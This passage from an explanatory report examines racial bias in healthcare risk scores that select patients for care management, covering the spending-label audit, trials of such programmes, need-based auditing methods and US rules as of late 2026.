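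Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. To see how much the doctors had contributed, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated four other ways of filling the same number of places. The first two kept the hospital's actual enrolment rate at each score level and changed only which patients got the places.

| How the places are filled | Black share of enrolled | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
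|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted spending overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The researchers credited the doctors with correcting a small part of the score's bias. That may overstate the doctors' effect, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). The patients they chose were also no sicker than patients picked at random. A model predicting chronic conditions would have found patients with nearly twice as many conditions, without changing how many places went to each level of the score.

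The doctors may have been looking for something other than illness. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016) examined this kind of review at Partners Healthcare, a Massachusetts network that used Impact Pro, the product in the audit, as a first filter. Software picked out Medicare patients with high scores and certain patterns of illness and hospital use, and primary care teams reviewed 2,685 of them. The teams judged 86.3% to be at high risk and referred 77.2% of those, or about two-thirds of all the patients reviewed.

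Patients were more likely to be judged high-risk if they were older, had recently been in hospital or had a growing number of diagnoses. At the second step, clinical need counted for much less, and doctors favoured older patients and those living in poorer areas. That could help a group with less access to care. But patients who had seen their primary care doctor more often in the past year were also more likely to be judged high-risk at the first step, which works against people who rarely get an appointment.

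Judgements of risk and referrals varied widely between practices. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share judged high-risk ranged from 36% to 99% across the 35 practices, and the share referred ranged from 18% to 96%. The analysis left out more than 40 other practices, mostly because they had given every patient the same answer. Two equally sick patients with the same score could therefore have very different chances of a place. The study did not report referrals by race.

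Doctors in other systems also seem to respond to past use of care when they choose patients for a programme. *Clinical Variables Associated with Physician-Driven Inclusion in a Special Management Program* compared complex patients whom doctors had chosen with similar patients they had not. The chosen patients had visited urgent care centres and emergency departments more often. The researchers matched the two sets of patients on ethnicity, so the comparison can't show whether doctors chose some ethnic groups more often than others.

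### How much of the gap a small programme can close

The hospital's figures show a limit to how much enrolment could improve the health of Black patients as a whole. On average, Black patients had 0.70 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active conditions, or about 3.3 conditions each.

If the programme had cured every one of those conditions, the other 96.7% of illness would have remained, among people outside the programme. The gap would have fallen by about 0.03, from 0.70 to 0.67, if Black and White enrollees were equally ill. It would have fallen by about 0.045 if Black enrollees had a quarter more conditions than White enrollees, as they did at the score's cut-off.

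Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have reached 7.6% of all conditions, or about 7.5 per person. Curing all of those conditions would have reduced the gap by about 0.16, to 0.54. That is over five times the effect of the actual list, so the choice of label greatly affects what the programme can reach. Even so, more than three-quarters of the gap would have remained.

If care brought only one condition under control for each person enrolled, the actual list would have narrowed the gap by 0.009 conditions. The best alternative would have narrowed it by 0.021, about 3% of the gap. Even giving all 1,300 places to Black patients would have lowered their average by only 0.11 conditions. Closing the whole gap this way would take about 8,350 places for Black patients, more than six times as many as the programme had.

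These sums cover a single year. Lasting improvements could accumulate as new patients enrol, and good care may prevent illnesses that a count of current conditions leaves out. But the limit comes mainly from the programme's size, which changing the score cannot alter.

### What randomised trials have found

The best-known trial tested the programme of the Camden Coalition, a New Jersey organisation whose approach other US cities had copied. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers randomly assigned 800 hospital patients with complex medical and social problems to the programme or to usual care. All had been admitted to hospital at least one other time in the previous six months. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients in the programme at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

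Patients received an average of 7.6 home visits, and 95% had at least three contacts with staff. Within 180 days, 62.3% were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of patients who got usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −6.0 to 7.6). The main results included subgroups by earlier admissions and preferred language but not by race, although 55% of the patients were Black and 30% Hispanic.

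The share of the programme's patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions fell just as steeply among patients who got usual care. Without that comparison, the fall would have looked like an effect of the programme. People tend to join such programmes when they are sickest, and many would have improved anyway, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

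In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) looked for a benefit among the patients most likely to take part fully. Several of the researchers worked for the Camden Coalition. The team trained a model on the treated patients to predict engagement, then applied it to both arms of the trial. Among the 20% most likely to engage, 19.0% of treated patients and 31.2% of control patients returned to hospital within 30 days. The difference at 180 days was not statistically significant.

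That subgroup had only 156 patients, and the model may have fitted the treated patients better than the others, which could exaggerate the effect. Compared with the whole trial, the subgroup had a larger share of Hispanic patients (52.6% against 29.5%) and smaller shares of Black patients (44.9% against 54.6%) and homeless patients (3.8% against 9.8%). Nobody in it had a recent arrest. A programme that picked the patients likeliest to engage would therefore leave out many of those with the greatest social needs.

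A much larger trial used a list based on spending. Duru, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients*, analysed 93,379 adults whom a national insurer had placed in the top 5% of spending and expected to stay there. Nurses telephoned the patients in the treatment group, reviewed their medicines and drew up a care plan. Only 26% of that group took part. In the control group, where patients could join through a doctor's referral or after a hospital stay, 5% did.

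Over the following year, the two groups had the same number of emergency visits and almost the same number of hospital admissions. Average costs fell by more than a third in both groups, from about $3,900 a month before the programme to $2,568 in the treatment group and $2,507 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no benefit when they estimated the effect on patients who took part only because the insurer had invited them, so low take-up did not explain the result. The published results have no breakdown by race.

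The clearest success came from Contra Costa County in California. *Effect of social needs case management on hospital use* (Brown, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which the county randomised 57,972 enrolments of adults on Medicaid whose risk was in the top 15%. The programme offered a year of help with medical care and with problems such as food and housing. The group offered the programme had 11% fewer hospital admissions, and 28% fewer admissions that earlier care might have prevented. Its emergency visits were about 4% lower, which was not clearly different from no change.

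*Conceptualizing the effective mechanisms of a social needs case management program* reports that the county's risk model predicted avoidable hospital and emergency use, so its list did not depend on total spending. The label experiments suggest this may have helped, but the care was also more intensive than the insurer's telephone calls. Each case manager had about 90 patients, and the 40% of enrollees who took part had an average of 17 contacts. The trial can't separate the effect of the list from that of the care.

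It is also one of the few trials to report a result by race. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Health system's social needs program reduced utilization* reported that admissions fell more among Black enrollees than in the group as a whole. The researchers thought the programme might have helped people overcome barriers such as earlier experiences of racism in health care. A larger benefit for Black patients would narrow a gap even if the list flagged every group at the same rate. But the savings of about $3.4 million covered only 17% of the year's costs, so a programme judged on its finances might be cut before it narrowed the gap.

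There is little other evidence on race. *Research Insights*, published by the US health care foundation NIHCM, summarises a study of two versions of case management in a Medicaid plan. Both removed the initial differences between African American and White members in visits to primary care and specialists, but only the more personal version removed the difference in hospital admissions. Differences in the use of care can narrow without the groups' health becoming more equal. Among 152 studies of social needs programmes in racially or ethnically mixed populations, reviewers found 44 that included race or ethnicity in the analysis, and none had enough participants to detect differences in effect between racial or ethnic groups.

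Some trials have had better results, including a randomised trial in Medicaid, listed by the managed care journal AJMC, in which complex care management significantly reduced both spending and hospital use. But *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 36 studies of case management that found no significant differences in total cost, deaths or use of care. Duru and colleagues note that some programmes improved patients' satisfaction and self-rated health, improvements that a trial counting only admissions and costs would miss.

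Flagging can also change care without any special programme. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* describes a trial in Wales that gave risk-prediction software, training and support to 32 general practices in random order. Across 230,099 people, emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and costs by £76 per person. The software may have prompted doctors to find and treat illness they had missed, or to send more people to hospital. We can't tell which from use of care alone.

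### Ranking patients by expected benefit

Instead of assuming that the sickest patients gain the most, a programme can rank patients by how much it would change their outcome:

need = expected uncontrolled conditions without the programme

benefit = expected uncontrolled conditions without the programme − expected uncontrolled conditions with it

Suppose one patient would have eight uncontrolled conditions without the programme and seven with it, and another would have four without it and two with it. Ranking by need puts the first patient ahead, but ranking by benefit puts the second ahead because the programme would help that patient twice as much.

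Benefit is harder to predict because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. DuBard and Jackson (2017), in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, describe how a North Carolina organisation, Community Care, estimated it from past records:

1. Using 14,839 patients who had not received care management, fit a model that predicts spending over the next six months.
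2. Apply the model to 23,455 patients who had received it, to estimate what each would otherwise have cost.
3. Subtract each patient's actual spending from that estimate and treat the difference as the saving.
4. Train a second model to predict the saving from the patient's earlier records, and use it to rank current patients.

The ranking differed sharply from one based on illness. Among patients with heart failure, chronic lung disease and another major chronic illness, only 14.6% scored high enough for priority. Gaps in taking prescribed medicines, and hospital use beyond what a patient's illnesses would predict, mattered more than any diagnosis. DuBard and Jackson estimated savings of $5,922 per patient over six months for the 5,000 people with the highest scores, compared with $1,650 for the 5,000 who scored highest on a standard Medicare risk measure.

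The advantage is probably smaller than that, because the comparison used the same patients whose records had produced the score, and the people without care management came from an earlier period rather than a randomised control group.

The method also uses spending as the label again. In the invented example of ten patients, controlling one condition and removing its cost would save $3,000 a year for a patient in group A but $2,000 for a patient in group B. The health benefit is identical, but a model that predicts savings ranks the patient in A higher.

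The error could be worse for some underserved patients. Someone who starts seeing a doctor and taking medicines regularly may cost more over the next six months, so a model that counts savings would record better care as a failure. Community Care's model included race and ethnicity, so it could learn lower savings for a whole group directly. DuBard and Jackson acknowledge that care management can have benefits other than savings.

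In DuBard and Jackson's study of 1.75 million Medicaid members, about 0.76% of African American members and 0.72% of everyone else scored high enough for priority, but the study did not compare how ill the two groups' flagged members were. Hispanic members reached the threshold about a quarter as often as other members (0.22% against 0.83%). Age may explain part of that difference, since children rarely had high scores, but the published figures do not break race and ethnicity down by age.

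Choosing whom to help by estimated benefit may work better than choosing by risk, even when the estimates are flawed. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compared the two approaches using benefit estimates from confounded data, in which the people who received help differed from those who did not in ways that also affected their outcomes. A policymaker seeking the largest total benefit would often do better with the biased estimates than with a risk ranking, even when the confounding was fairly severe. The same was typically true for policymakers who gave extra weight to people who were worse off.

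This finding depends on having enough data to estimate benefit reliably if there were no confounding, and care management may not have that much. The Camden trial, with 800 patients, could detect only a fall in readmissions of at least about 10 percentage points across the whole group, and estimating benefit separately for different kinds of patient takes far more people. Randomisation would remove the confounding, but the label bias would remain if the trial measured benefit in dollars.

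## What audits and rules check: how often groups are flagged or how sick the flagged are

Few health systems run trials of their care programmes, so most checks on a risk score look only at the list of patients it flags. The easiest thing to check is how often each group is flagged, because this requires only the flags and each patient's group. Checking how sick the flagged patients are takes more data and a decision about what counts as need.

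### The selection-rate ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors often express the comparison as a ratio instead of a gap:

selection-rate ratio = selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A

Selection parity means that two groups are selected at equal rates, so the ratio of their rates is 1. The usual benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, and the employer would be expected to explain the difference. The guidelines cover jobs, so the threshold applies to a care programme only by analogy.

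The table applies it to the hospital audit and to the MEPS studies, using unrounded selection rates where the published figures allow.

| List of flagged patients | Black rate ÷ White rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Group below four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, vendor's score | 1.6 | 0.63 | White |
| Hospital, total-spending model | 1.2 | 0.82 | None |
| Hospital, avoidable-spending model | 2.0 | 0.51 | White |
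| Hospital, chronic-conditions model | 2.7 | 0.37 | White |
| MEPS, spending label | 0.64 | 0.64 | Black |
| MEPS, spending label, reweighed | 1.11 | 0.90 | None |
| MEPS, hospital-use label | 1.15 | 0.87 | None |

Under the rule, the vendor's score shows no problem for Black patients, although they were sicker than White patients with the same score. Read literally, the rule treats White patients as the disadvantaged group. Of the three models that the researchers trained at the hospital, only the total-spending model passes, and it flagged patients with fewer chronic conditions than the other two did. The models do worse under the rule as their labels get closer to measuring illness.

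In MEPS, the spending model failed an audit of flag rates before reweighing and passed it afterwards. The audit does not measure health, and flagged people from different groups still differed on some measures of illness after reweighing.

The ratio also changes with the size of the programme. In the worked model's large-shortfall example, it is 0.63 when the programme flags 3% of patients, 0.70 when it flags 10%, and 0.85 when it flags 50%, which is high enough for the score to pass. The need gap at the cut-off is 0.5 in all three cases.

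Borrowing the threshold also leaves out half of the employment test. An employer with a low ratio can still show that its selection procedure measures something the job requires, and much of the guidelines' text explains how to do so. This second step is closer to the question of need. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison wanted strong guards and used body size as a proxy for strength, much as spending is used as a proxy for need. It never tested strength, and the Court ruled that it had discriminated against women.

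The rule is losing its official standing in employment. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office dropped its references to them the next month. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind parts of them from January 2027. Employers may still face claims over unequal effects because that liability does not depend on the guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

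### An audit that measures need

When the hospital audit came out in 2019, Obermeyer told Scientific American that developers should check for "a parity of predictions" before a product reaches patients. That phrase could mean equal selection rates. Under the much more specific definition in the playbook, published two years later, an algorithm is biased if two people with the same score have different needs depending on their race or another sensitive attribute.

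The procedure below follows the playbook, except that the last step extends to care management a check that the playbook recommends for emergency triage.

1. **Name the goal.** Ask which decision the score informs and what it would ideally measure. For care management, the playbook's answer is health needs for which extra help can make a difference.
2. **Find the label.** Ask what the model predicts, and compare the answer with the goal.
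3. **Choose measures of need.** Use several that are separate from the label and, as far as possible, equally accurate in each group.
4. **Compare need at each score.** Sort patients into bands by score, such as percentiles, and plot each group's average need in every band, with its margin of error.
5. **Test the difference at the cut-off.**
6. **Compare the groups' coverage.**

The second step can take some persistence. In the playbook's example, an analyst asks the team that uses a "risk engine" which variable the engine predicts. The team replies that it predicts risk. The analyst then finds in the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's medical costs.

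The playbook also recommends checking whether the score predicts its own label equally well in each group, and whether the training data include enough people from each. These checks can catch tools that have the right target but measure it less accurately for one group. The playbook's example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and is less accurate for Black patients. In their work with health organisations, the researchers found that the wrong target was a far more common problem, and a score with the wrong target can pass both checks.

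For the fifth step, the playbook suggests comparing the groups' average need among all patients above the cut-off, such as those with the top 2% of scores. Using only patients in a narrow band around the cut-off gives stronger evidence of a biased score, as in the worked model, but leaves fewer patients to compare.

An audit with fewer patients is more likely to miss a gap in health need. At the audited hospital, one percentile of scores held about 1,000 patient-years, perhaps 180 of them from Black patients. If the number of chronic conditions in that band has a standard deviation of 3, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 0.5 conditions, small enough to detect the one-condition gap the audit found. A health system a tenth of that size would have a margin of about 1.5 and could easily miss the same gap. It could reduce the margin by widening the band, combining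 several years or pooling its records with other systems.

Measuring coverage also accounts for the patients the list leaves out. How much weight it deserves depends on the decision. The playbook argues that accurate scores matter most in care management, because giving a place to someone who does not need it takes it from someone who does. A quick first assessment in an emergency department takes fewer resources, so missing a critical illness is worse than assessing someone unnecessarily.

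The researchers tested this at a large academic medical centre that used the Emergency Severity Index, a triage tool based on a nurse's judgement and the resources a patient will probably use. They asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then turned the answers into diagnoses and test results they could look up in the records. The tool caught these conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients.

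Tipton and colleagues describe two studies in which the same tool rated patients from racial and ethnic minority groups as less urgent than White patients. The researchers in those studies acknowledged that the minority patients might have arrived with milder problems. Selection rates could not show whether that was true or the tool had underrated how sick they were. Checking patients for specific critical conditions is a way to find out.

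Coverage, the share of high-need patients who are flagged, can differ between groups even when the score ranks patients perfectly. If a programme has places for 3% of patients and 10% have high need, a perfect ranking covers only 30% of high-need patients, and it covers a larger share in the group whose high-need patients are sickest. A difference in coverage is therefore a reason to recheck the gap in need between groups at the cut-off before blaming the score.

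A hospital can do most of this audit without the vendor because it needs the stored scores, each patient's group and its own medical records, but not the model. If the audit finds a gap, the playbook advises retraining the model on a label closer to the goal, repeating the comparison with the new scores, and suspending the algorithm if neither the model nor its data can be improved.

### What fairness research usually measures

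MEPS is a convenient test dataset for fairness methods because it is public and records race, diagnoses, self-rated health and use of care for the same people. AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, includes a MEPS tutorial framed as a care management problem. The tutorial bases its label on use of care, adding up a person's office visits, outpatient visits, emergency visits, nights in hospital and days of home health care over the year and counting anyone with a total of ten or more as a case. A ten-night hospital stay counts the same as ten clinic appointments, and a sick person who manages to get only four doctor's appointments and no other care is not counted as a case.

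The tutorial compares non-Hispanic White people with everyone else. It reports balanced accuracy and several measures of how predictions differ between the two groups, including the ratio of their flagging rates. It uses four-fifths as a guide to an acceptable ratio. It does not report how sick the flagged people are, even though the model's inputs include diagnoses and self-rated health. The 2025 fairness framework that defined a case as ten or more visits used essentially the same label. Singh and Ramamurthy's tables show that the survey can support a fuller comparison.

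Studies of other health data have a similar gap. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, all of which judged their methods by group fairness metrics. These included selection parity, equal opportunity and calibration within groups, which researchers can calculate from a model's predictions and its own label. Nine studies resampled or reweighted the training data, and only three, including the hospital audit, changed the outcome the model predicted.

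Most of the studies (85%) reported that their method reduced bias, but that figure depends on how they measured bias, and none of them tested a method in a working clinic. Gadhoumi and colleagues define algorithmic bias as systematic differences in a model's accuracy or calibration between groups. By that definition, the hospital's score was nearly unbiased in predicting spending.

The AHRQ review by Tipton and colleagues covered 44 studies of ways to reduce racial and ethnic disparities linked to algorithms. It sorted their results into health outcomes, access to care and quality of care, which are closer to what a patient would notice. A few of the studies examined what happened after an algorithm came into use. Before US transplant centres adopted a new score for allocating lungs, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients on the waiting list died or became too sick for a transplant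 within three years. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. This before-and-after comparison measures the outcome the score was meant to change, though it can't rule out other improvements in care over the same period.

Checklists have started to cover the choice of label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) has 11 questions, and the first is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Wang and colleagues applied the checklist to four widely used models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four predict use of care, which the researchers considered an inadequate proxy for need. They found no validation study that compared how well any of the models worked for Black and White patients.

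### US rules in December 2026

New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in 2019 in response to an audit's finding about patients' health needs. They demanded proof that Impact Pro did not discriminate but left room for argument about what would count as proof. UnitedHealth could have cited Black patients' higher selection rate or the accuracy of Impact Pro's spending forecasts, but neither would have addressed the finding about need.

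The main federal provision is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including by predicting risk or allocating resources. A hospital that uses a risk score to choose patients for extra care would therefore normally fall under the rule.

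The rule's general ban on discriminating through such tools took effect in July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, health organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) ties this duty to a tool's inputs and does not mention the label it was trained on.

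That approach is poorly suited to a score like the audited hospital's, which left race out. A hospital would probably still have had to identify the score because it used age and sex, but someone reviewing those two inputs would have little reason to look for racial bias in the spending label. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the rule does not directly address implicit bias.

HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter explaining the rule, does not require a specific test. It suggests asking vendors which inputs their tools use and checking whether a tool's output changes when the recorded race or sex changes. The hospital's score would pass that check for race because race was not an input. The letter also suggests auditing tools in real use but does not specify whether to compare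 selection rates, accuracy or need. A hospital could run the need audit as one of its reasonable efforts, but the rule does not require it.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The other provisions, including the one on decision support tools, remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026). Enforcement is less certain. As the May 2025 deadline approached, the American College of Radiology warned that a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions unclear.

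Federal policy on unequal effects has changed more sharply. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, and the regulations under it used to cover neutral policies with unequal effects. The Department of Justice (2025) removed that liability from its own regulations in December 2025. HHS followed with a rule in July 2026. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, HHS issued the rule without a public comment period.

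A spending label chosen for convenience is a neutral policy with unequal effects, so these regulations no longer cover it unless there is evidence of intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as part of that evidence. Its announcement did not explain what the change means for Section 1557, which relies on Title VI for its ban on race discrimination.

HHS also said that the old regulations had encouraged "racial balancing", so separate cut-offs for each race, one way to reach selection parity, now look legally riskier. The programme can replace the label without treating two patients with the same records differently because of their race.

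Disclosure rules are about to shrink as well. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, the data behind it, its known risks, and how well it performed in validation (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These facts bear mainly on accuracy, although a careful buyer could use them to question the choice of label. On 26 October 2026, HHS's health technology office, ONC, finalised a rule that removes the requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

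ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce burden and support innovation. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, hospitals that want this information will have to negotiate for it in their contracts or rely on what the vendor chooses to publish.
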